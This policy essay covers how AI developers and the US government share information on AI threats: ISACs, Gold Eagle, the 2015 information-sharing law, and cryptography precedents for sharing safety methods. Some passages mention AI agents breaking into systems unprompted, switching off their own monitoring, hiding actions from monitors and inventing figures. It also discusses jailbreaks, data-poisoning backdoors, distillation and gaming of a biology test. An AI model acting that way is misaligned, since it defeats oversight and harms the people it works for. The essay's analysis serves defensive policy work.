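In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. The plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber office. The ISAC would share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors, and would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry.

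By February 2026 the government had only a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters that agencies were still considering "a couple of different options" and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to set up a parallel group later. In a sense the Forum's exchange, then almost a year old, was already such a group. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the government also wanted to avoid copying what private groups were doing.

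IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, argued against creating a separate ISAC for AI, because AI is one of many tools attackers use and nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or malicious software. It adds in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government could immediately share what it knows about AI threats through the processes it already uses for sensitive intelligence. IT-ISAC has its own forums on AI threats, and ISACs exchange information with one another. Each ISAC also knows what its own members need, which matters because a hospital and a power company may face the same AI-written malware but have to protect very different equipment.

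CISA also had a channel, and in January 2025 it released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security among agencies, companies and foreign partners (CISA (2025)).

IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in avoiding a competitor, but its argument is strong for attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A bank's security team can, for example, block an address that sends AI-written phishing emails. The argument is weaker for problems inside the models. The same team can do little with a report that a model fakes its activity logs, because the people who can fix that work at a handful of developers, and a center built around banks or hospitals has no particular reason to know them.

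The government has since focused on cybersecurity instead. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days from June 2 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the industry's voluntary help. The clearinghouse was to check software flaws, keep organizations from searching for the same ones, and coordinate the release of patches. The White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

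Through Gold Eagle, a White House initiative, AI developers and companies that run essential services can now tell one another about flaws that AI has found in their software. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the developers include some that release open models, though the White House did not name them. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At its launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the program could help organizations decide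 which flaws to patch first.

Gold Eagle does part of what an AI-ISAC might have done, which may have made the AI-ISAC less urgent. But it is meant to handle flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, so it wouldn't cover jailbreaks or safety methods.

Companies also have to keep track of which part of the government is in charge. CISA used to lead the government's work on software flaws, but putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse reduced that role (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In October the president told the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). CISA has had no visible part in the task force, and experts worry that this will hurt work with infrastructure operators (Geller,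 *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026), which was much the same problem the AI-ISAC was supposed to solve 16 months earlier.

### Free-riding

Even a well-designed channel is of little use if no one shares information through it. Economists studied this problem soon after the first ISACs opened.

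In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled companies that each spend on security until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of protection. When companies share what they learn, each gets some protection from the others' spending, so it spends less itself. Overall security can rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending. Either way, a company can reach its original level of security for less money.

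Suppose two companies each want $12 million worth of protection, and half of what either one learns is useful to the other. If both share, each can spend $8 million and get another $4 million worth from its rival. But a company's own reports help only the rival, so if it stops sending them, it saves some trouble and still receives the $4 million worth. The rival can reason the same way, and once both stop, each has to spend the full $12 million or accept less protection. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that without some added incentive to share, companies will hold back and invest too little.

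Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modeled companies that compete for customers and decide how much security information to share and how much to spend on security. In their model, a company that shares more has reason to spend more, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, and that larger companies benefit more.

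Gal-Or and Ghose's result seems to conflict with the experience of the nuclear industry, where utilities cooperated partly because they did not compete. Both can be true, because the effect of competition on sharing depends on whether a breach makes customers distrust the whole industry or switch to a competitor. Chatbots are close substitutes, so the result favors sharing among AI developers, but only if security helps sell the product and an accident hurts all of them.

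Free access and legal protection were not enough to sustain sharing through the US government's automated exchange of threat indicators. CISA runs the exchange, which lets companies and agencies send indicators to one another. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators passing through it fell steeply between 2020 and 2022. This number doesn't measure usefulness, since one good warning is worth more than many outdated addresses. The drop alone also does not prove free-riding, because the total can collapse when one large contributor leaves.

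In a group of six, members could easily see who never sends anything, but it would be harder to know why. A developer that tests its models carelessly will find few jailbreaks to report, so it may look like a free-rider, although careless testing is the worse failing. A quota would push it to look harder, but could also fill the channel with trivial reports. The Forum's brief warns about this kind of noise, which makes important reports easier to miss. A quota that counted only jailbreaks above a certain severity might work better, and the scale the Forum proposed in November could supply the threshold.

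### When sharing pays

The formula for the value of inspections, d × (L − G), also gives the value of warnings. For warnings, d is the amount by which sharing cuts the rival's yearly chance of an accident, and L − G is still the company's net loss from that accident. The company gains from sharing if this value is more than c, the yearly cost of sharing.

Suppose sharing cuts the rival's risk by one percentage point but costs the company $100 million a year in lost competitive advantage and $5 million in paperwork, such as having lawyers review each message. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

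| The company's loss from the rival's accident | Yearly value of sharing | Result after the $105 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | Gains $95 million |
| $10.5 billion | $105 million | Breaks even |
| $5 billion | $50 million | Loses $55 million |

Two sensible executives could disagree about whether to share the same information because one expects an accident to bring a crackdown on the whole industry and the other expects it to ruin only the company responsible.

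Sharing with several rivals at once can be worth more to a company than sharing with one. If an accident at any rival would cost the company only $5 billion, a message that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $50 million when it reaches one rival and $250 million when it reaches five. The paperwork hardly grows, and the competitive cost might not grow much either if the company loses its advantage as soon as one rival has the information. But if each additional rival takes another $100 million of business, the total cost, including paperwork, is $505 million, and the company is better off not sharing.

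The threat of exclusion can also make sharing worthwhile. Suppose the other members' reports are worth $80 million a year to the company, and those members would cut it off if it contributed nothing. With a single rival and a $5 billion loss, sharing is now worth $130 million to the company and costs it $105 million. INPO's members face a similar threat, with their insurance also at stake. The Forum's members may not, since no one has described what would happen to a company that received reports but contributed none.

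The public has more at stake than the company does. If an accident at the rival would do $100 billion of damage in total, cutting its annual chance by one percentage point is worth $1 billion a year to society. A company that would bear $5 billion of the damage gets only $50 million of that benefit, less than the $100 million it protects by withholding the information, so it doesn't share. Much of that $100 million is not a loss to society, because the rival would gain the business the company lost.

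The competitive cost of sharing depends heavily on what a company shares. Few customers choose a chatbot because its maker knows about one more jailbreak, so sharing one may cost little more than the paperwork. If sharing costs $5 million, it is worthwhile even if the rival's accident would cost the company just over $500 million. Giving away a training method that also makes the model more useful could easily cost $100 million or more. This may be why the Forum's agreement explicitly lists jailbreaks but has no category for methods.

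## Legal protection for companies that share

Lawyers check what a company sends its rivals because even an honest warning can get the company into legal trouble. Suppose criminals use a jailbreak to make a frontier developer's model break into hospital networks. The developer wants to send the jailbreak and details of the criminals' accounts to five rivals and the federal government.

A customer named in the message might sue for breach of privacy. An antitrust authority might suspect that rivals who exchange private messages also fix prices. If the message repeats what the developer's lawyers concluded about the attacks, the developer may lose its legal privilege, the right to keep such advice out of court. Once an agency has a copy, a journalist or competitor can request it under public-records laws, and a regulator could treat it as proof that the developer's safeguards were weak.

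The 2015 Act, the main American law on sharing cybersecurity information, reduces all of these risks. But it covers only two kinds of information, and several of its protections apply only to what a company sends the government.

### What the Act protects

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice explain both terms in their *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which does not bind courts.

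Under the Act, a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of several listed items, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat that the law does not forbid disclosing. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or its information.

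A defensive measure is a technique, device or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability when applied to an information system. The term includes firewall rules but not breaking into an attacker's computer in return.

The sharing must also have a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect a system or its information. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In the hospital case, the developer could include an email address the criminals used but would have to remove patients' names. Recipients must obey lawful restrictions the sender sets, which could presumably include a Traffic Light Protocol label.

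| Protection | Sent to a rival or an ISAC | Sent through Homeland Security's system |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes |
| The Act overrides conflicting federal and state laws | Yes | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Applies only between companies |
| The sender keeps legal privilege and trade secret protection | No | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Only once a government has it | Yes |
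| Regulators cannot use it to punish a company | Only once a government has it | Yes |

*Protection from liability* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2024) requires courts to "promptly" dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing that follows the Act's rules. If the developer sends its warning to an ISAC and the ISAC mishandles it, only the ISAC loses this protection.

A company that sends information directly to the FBI usually isn't protected from lawsuits, though it gets the other protections for information sent to the government. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already sent through Homeland Security's system, and for reports to its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

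Regulators may use what companies share to help write cybersecurity rules, but not in an enforcement action. The Act does not stop regulators from acting on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere. Companies that share must still file any incident report that another law requires.

The Act preserves legal privilege when a company gives information to the federal government, but it has no similar rule for giving it to a competitor. This gap matters most for a group like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share information with one another. A developer in such a group would be wise to send its rivals the technical facts and leave out its lawyers' opinion of them.

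### A jailbreak, a misbehaving model and a training method

The hospital jailbreak fits the Act well because it helped the attackers get into computer systems. DHS and DOJ also let a company describe other techniques the same attackers use.

Coverage becomes doubtful if someone uses the same jailbreak to get instructions for making a poison, because the danger is to people and the Act protects information systems. The developer could argue that the model's refusals are a security control that the jailbreak defeats. A court might reply that refusing to discuss poisons does not protect any computer. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, which probably rules out many minor jailbreaks, such as one that gets a chatbot to write a forbidden kind of story.

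A record of a model's unprompted misbehavior is harder to classify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their actions resembled those the Act describes, and its definition of a threat does not require the attacker to be a person. But the Senate's report on the bill described the information it covered as techniques and malware "used by malicious actors", and nobody had told these agents to attack. Information about how they got in would probably still qualify for protection, because the weakness they used is a security vulnerability no matter who finds it.

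An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside the company also reveals a vulnerability, because the Act's definition includes any feature of software or of a procedure that could help defeat a security control. An agent that invents earnings figures does not obviously threaten any system. Other developers might learn a lot from either case, but the company could be confident of legal protection only when sharing information about the first.

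The amount of detail a company shares can also affect its protection. DHS and DOJ warn that the Act may not cover the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs shared in bulk, although a company can extract the relevant parts. A developer could therefore share the few lines that show how an agent got past its monitor, but it would take more of a risk by sharing thousands of pages of the agent's reasoning, which researchers might need to work out why the agent did it.

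Legal protection for sharing a training method depends on what the method prevents. Training a model to ignore commands that attackers hide in web pages protects an information system, so a developer could reasonably call it a defensive measure. The case is weaker for a method that makes a model follow a written list of rules, because blocking help with hacking may be only one of its many uses. A method that stops a model from flattering its users has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Even the first method might not qualify if the companies shared it mainly to make their products more attractive.

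Sharing is not illegal just because the Act does not cover it, but the company has to rely on its contracts and on ordinary law, as it would for any other exchange with a competitor.

The Act does not protect sharing with foreign governments, so it would not cover an American developer that sent the hospital jailbreak to the British government's AI institute. It can protect sharing with a foreign company, unless the company counts as a "foreign power" under American intelligence law.

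### A safe harbor for attacks on machine learning

The Act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Congress could expand the definitions when it renews the law.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the law's current wording could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he would "absolutely" add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In a distillation attack, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers.

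New wording might help with distillation, for example. Someone who copies a model this way may use ordinary accounts and receive only answers that the model gives to any customer. If these are consumer accounts, the copier may have violated only the terms of service, and the Act excludes such violations.

Data poisoning is closer to the existing definition because the attacker is trying to corrupt the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. A developer that found such documents could tell its rivals to remove them from their training data. But the attacker may only have posted text on a website where anyone is allowed to post, so a cautious lawyer might be unsure whether this was an "unauthorized effort" against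 an information system.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend an AI-ISAC through which frontier developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence about threats like these. Its members would have more reason to contribute if Congress amended the Act to name poisoning and distillation. This narrow safe harbor would settle most of the doubt about whether the Act covers sharing information on attacks on models. It would not cover records of a model's own misbehavior, which involve no attack, and it would cover a training method only if the method defended against a listed attack.

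It would also leave a problem with how companies respond to a warning. Suppose one developer tells the others which customers it suspects of distillation, and they all close those customers' accounts. Even if each is protecting itself, the Act does not authorize competitors to exchange customer lists or organize a boycott. A customer that had done nothing wrong could also lose access to every leading model at once. The developers would be safer sharing the pattern of suspicious questions and letting each company check its own accounts.

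### Price and pace

Antitrust officials had few objections to cybersecurity sharing even before the Act. In 2000 the Justice Department (DOJ) reviewed a proposed sharing program. In 2014 DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission reaffirmed the conclusions of that review in a policy statement. DHS and DOJ quote the two agencies' view that "properly designed" sharing of threat information "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns".

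The 2014 statement explains how two agencies interpret the law, so it gives companies some reassurance if the Act lapses, but it does not stop a private company or a state from suing. The Act exempts sharing from federal antitrust law and similar state laws, as long as companies are helping one another deal with a cybersecurity threat.

The exemption does not allow companies to fix prices, divide up customers or exchange information about prices, costs or future competitive plans. These limits are meant to keep companies from using security as a cover for collusion. The limit on cost information could make even an innocent exchange about a safety method awkward, because engineers would want to know how much the method adds to the cost of running a model.

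Agreements about the pace of AI development are harder to judge than agreements about price. Suppose two developers discover that their next models can hide what they are doing from monitors. If only one delays its release, it may lose customers to the other. Agreeing to delay together avoids this and gives both time to fix the problem, but it also lets them keep selling their older models without competing against a better one. An outsider would have trouble telling whether they had agreed for safety or for profit, and they could have done so for both reasons.

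The Act would probably protect the two companies when they told each other about the weakness in their monitoring, but it would not protect an exchange of release dates, which are part of a company's competitive plans. The companies could share the evidence and decide separately whether to wait, but both might then release too soon for fear of losing customers. Congress could allow joint delays under a regulator's supervision, which would be less open to abuse than an exemption that let the companies judge their own motives.

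### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired on September 30, 2025. Companies went without its protections for six weeks, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, changing only the expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains.

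The law lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on February 3. That extension ran to September 30 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Companies that had shared information during the lapses were therefore protected, but they could not have counted on this when they shared it. A further stopgap moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

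On December 5, 2026, the Act was six days from expiring. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, wanted a long-term renewal, but that there had been none by late November.

A dispute over online speech, largely unrelated to threat indicators, is holding up renewal of the Act. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to past work on online content by CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials as the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. Peters has sponsored two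 bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035.

The Trump administration's cyber officials also want a simple extension. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House version of the bill has one, but the Senate version does not.

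Congress could also use a spending bill or pass another short extension. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, who is in line to replace him, has cosponsored a ten-year extension, but Paul has slowed cybersecurity bills before while in the minority (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*).

It is unclear how much harm the lapses have done. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act, companies might share less and their exchange of threat information could even collapse. Daniel has not seen "too much change", but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Firms with long-standing arrangements probably expected Congress to renew the law. AI developers setting up new exchanges have less established practice to rely on.

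### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The Act protects particular pieces of information, but companies also need somewhere to talk to officials about problems that don't fit into an alert, such as how they would respond together to a large attack.

From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) brought federal agencies together with companies that run power, water, communications and other essential services. Industry members organized and governed their own councils, according to CISA. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public.

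The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) with a notice on March 12, 2025, according to CISA's archived page *Federal Register* (2023). CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that many companies felt blindsided and lost access to threat intelligence and other help.

Its replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Homeland Security established it in a notice dated July 1, 2026, listed in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). It provides for sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils. AI developers might fit best in a cross-sector council, since their models can affect both hospitals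 and power companies.

The old council, CIPAC, was exempt from public-meeting rules, as CISA's notice renewing its charter shows, so ANCHOR-CI's exemption is not the key difference that CyberScoop describes. Industry is worried about liability instead. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that the new system lacks the liability protections that made companies willing to share without fear of regulators. Errol Weiss of the health sector's ISAC has raised the same concern, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

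While the 2015 Act is in force, a company could still share a threat indicator under it at an ANCHOR-CI meeting. But a developer's security chief might tell the meeting that the company doubts it could shut down a runaway agent at night. If that remark does not describe a specific vulnerability, it may not count as an indicator, and a regulator at the meeting could act on it. The security chief therefore has good reason to keep quiet about something officials would want to know.

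A separate federal program protects some nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, this includes information about threatened attacks on essential systems. The program might cover a warning that an AI agent had attacked a power company, but a developer's general doubts about its own safeguards would be harder to include.

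ANCHOR-CI was still not running in early November. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat expected to lead the House homeland security committee from January, promised to make sure it would "eventually" run.

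## Why a safety method is harder to share than a flaw or an incident

Better legal protection would make companies more willing to warn one another about jailbreaks and break-ins. It would do less to encourage them to share safety methods, because a company that shares a method usually has more to fear from competitors than from legal action.

The training technique that makes a model follow a written list of rules may stay useful for years, and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. It also improves the product, since businesses will pay more for a chatbot that reliably follows their instructions.

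A rival may not even need to hire one of those engineers. If its researchers hear that the technique has the model grade its own replies against the rules, they may work out the rest with just a few weeks of experiments.

Outsiders also need to test a method before anyone relies on it. This is harder than testing a jailbreak, which either gets the forbidden answer or doesn't. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the two attacks on cryptography that Anthropic published in July. Anyone can check the attack on a weaker version of the HAWK signature scheme by running it for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the key. The attack on a weakened AES cipher is a subtler gain in speed that takes experts to confirm. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

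Testing a safety method can show that a model breaks its rules, but not that it never will. A model that breaks them in 0.03% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing all of 10,000 random tests. At 10 million conversations a day, it would break its rules about 3,000 times a day. Attackers will also try things that random tests leave out.

### Public-key encryption

Cryptography is the closest historical parallel because its methods are also ideas that people can remember and others can discover independently.

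In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. The armed forces struggled to distribute huge numbers of keys, but people assumed this was unavoidable. Then James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report on private phone calls. It described a scheme in which the person receiving the call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards, so an eavesdropper heard only the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key.

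Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for something "so clearly impossible". Once he thought to ask whether coded messages could work without a shared key, he proved in a few minutes that they could. He wrote up the proof in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973. In Cocks's version, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only the product, N. Anyone can then encode a message M as the remainder after dividing M^N by N. Decoding it requires P and Q, which are extremely hard to work out from N.

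Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American academics who knew nothing of this work, published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical system almost the same as Cocks's. GCHQ did not publicly disclose its discovery until 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

Secrecy therefore gave GCHQ a lead of about three years over the public. Ellis declines to describe any applications, so it is hard to know what the agency did with it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency never understood what it had. Digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message, did not occur to the British, perhaps because soldiers seldom deal with strangers. Schneier adds that the British did not think of using the method to distribute keys. That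 is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with the problem of keys and says that another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later devised a way for two people to create a shared one. But the lead does not seem to have produced much equipment. Schneier dates the first military device to use the technology to the 1980s, long after academics had developed it in public.

### A cipher with a hidden strength

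In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became an American standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The full cipher was public, but the reasons for its design stayed secret until Coppersmith (1994) gave them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Coppersmith had been on the design team, which knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers.

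The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes in the secret key with an operation, written ⊕, that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are corresponding pieces of the two messages and k is the key, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The key cancels out, so the attacker can track the difference without knowing the key. The difference then goes through a set of lookup tables, which can change it in several ways, and the attacker guesses the most likely one. If enough guesses are right, the attacker can work back to the key.

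IBM chose tables in which no such bet would win more than one time in four, and arranged the cipher so that a difference would have to pass through many of them. If the bets are independent, the chance of winning n in a row is at most (1/4)^n. The design requires an average of at least 1.6 bets per round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that matter, so the chance of winning them all is at most about one in 275 billion. The attack that academics eventually published is impractical because the target would have to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

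After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the technique secret to protect the American lead in cryptography. This secret lasted much longer than GCHQ's. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack.

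From 1977 to 1990, banks that used DES had protection against an attack that hardly anyone had heard of. An AI developer could similarly protect its customers by selling a model that it trained with a secret safety method. But because the DES method was secret, designers elsewhere went on building ciphers with a weakness that IBM knew how to avoid. The NSA may have counted this as a benefit, but rival AI models with avoidable weaknesses would endanger everyone. The secrecy also made people suspect that the NSA had hidden a trap door in DES. A Senate committee cleared the agency, but many academics were not convinced, and Coppersmith was still trying to dispel the suspicion in 1994.

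Nobody could have known in 1974 that one secret would last about three years and the other 16. AI may make long secrets rarer, because someone with a good enough model might rediscover a method without having to steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

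### Asking to see papers first

The American government also tried to influence what academics published about cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned a professional society that presenting certain papers might break export law. Separately, the patent office ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison, then withdrew the order after protests. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed.

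A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each paper with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal would have to make the changes.

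By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the outcome. The scheme seems to have burdened researchers little. How much it protected is less clear, because a researcher with a truly dangerous result, the kind of "blockbuster" paper the NSA worried about, could have chosen not to submit it. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, worried that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. A 1981 report for NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, expected good cryptography to make new kinds of electronic business possible and warned that the civilian economy would lose opportunities if policy did not change.

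Wallerstein doubted that the model would suit other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also knew the subject at least as well as they did. AI safety is a much larger field, and no agency has that kind of lead over the companies. AI companies also hold many of the methods and can keep them secret without asking anyone, so a voluntary review of papers would miss any they never write up.

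### Three methods and four sharing arrangements

The arrangements for sharing flaws and incidents suit some safety methods much better than others. The table applies these arrangements to three examples: a set of questions that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge, a filter that blocks harmful requests (along with the jailbreaks used to train it), and the rule-following technique.

| | Biology test | Filter and jailbreaks | Rule-following technique |
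|---|---|---|---|
| Trust tiers | Overall scores for everyone, questions for a few testers | Design for many, jailbreaks for frontier developers, working filter for fewer | Weak, because a short description may give it away |
| Embargo | No safe end date for the most dangerous questions | Works for jailbreaks that developers can fix | Nothing to wait for |
| Anonymity | Easy | Harder, because a jailbreak may reveal whose model it targets | Little use, because recipients need to question the inventors |
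| Enforcement | Hidden questions can expose cheating | Marked copies can help trace a leak | Misuse is very hard to detect |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already built biology datasets together. If a biology test leaked, an attacker could use its questions as a guide to what is worth learning, and a developer could train its model to refuse those questions without making it refuse similar ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 40% of such questions, and its developer trains it to refuse half of the questions in the test. Its rate of dangerous answers on the test falls to 20%, but its rate on new questions is still 40%. A neutral body could catch this by keeping some questions private and comparing the model's results on them with its results on the shared ones.

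The owner of the test may not need to hand over the questions, because it could run the test on a rival's model and report the result. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Neither company had to explain how it had trained its models.

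The filter is a method, but the jailbreaks that come with it are flaws, so it makes sense to share them separately. Other frontier developers could get the jailbreaks immediately and use them to fix their own models. The working filter needs more protection, because an attacker with a copy can practice on it in private. Suppose each new wording of a harmful request has a 0.1% chance of getting through. An attacker who loses their account on the live service after 20 tries has about a 2% chance of success. An attacker who makes 10,000 tries on a private copy is almost certain to succeed. A developer could share the filter's design instead of a working copy and let each rival train its own version, so an attack on one would not automatically work on the rest.

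The rule-following technique is the hardest to share. A promise to use it only for safety would barely limit a rival, because a model that follows its rules better is also a better product. Letting rivals use the technique commercially and charging them for it may be more realistic. If sharing it with five rivals costs the inventor $100 million a year in lost business, an annual license fee of $20 million from each would cover the loss. Small developers and universities would need a much lower fee.

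Much of the technique may also be public. Anthropic has published Constitutional AI, and OpenAI has published Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a model a tool for looking up the relevant policy clauses when a request appears to break the rules. The clauses are stored separately, so someone could presumably replace them with a list of political taboos. Restricting a new technique would therefore protect only the improvements it makes on these published methods.

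### How developers build censorship into models

Ball and Hackemann say developers can censor a model at three points. Before training, Chinese companies filter out problematic material and build lists of forbidden keywords. During training, they teach the model to refuse, and the internet regulator reportedly has them prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its answers are acceptable. In 2024 the regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including President Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy, which is already a kind of written rulebook. Once a model is in use, a separate filter can remove what it writes. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi with a refusal.

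These tools can be simple. The Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT appear to use canned texts to refuse some questions about political figures, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on 646 sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned only an error message. More often the model answered but left things out or substituted a different framing, which a reader could easily miss.

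Researchers disagree about how much of R1's censorship is in the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the censorship persists across languages and carries over to models trained on R1's answers, which suggests that it comes from training. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, found that R1 differed clearly from mostly Western models while a copy hosted by Amazon did not. The company that runs a model can evidently change its answers a good deal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship comes from both training and filters on the server. Because the weights are public, independent groups have retrained or edited the model to answer questions it used to refuse, while keeping most of its abilities.

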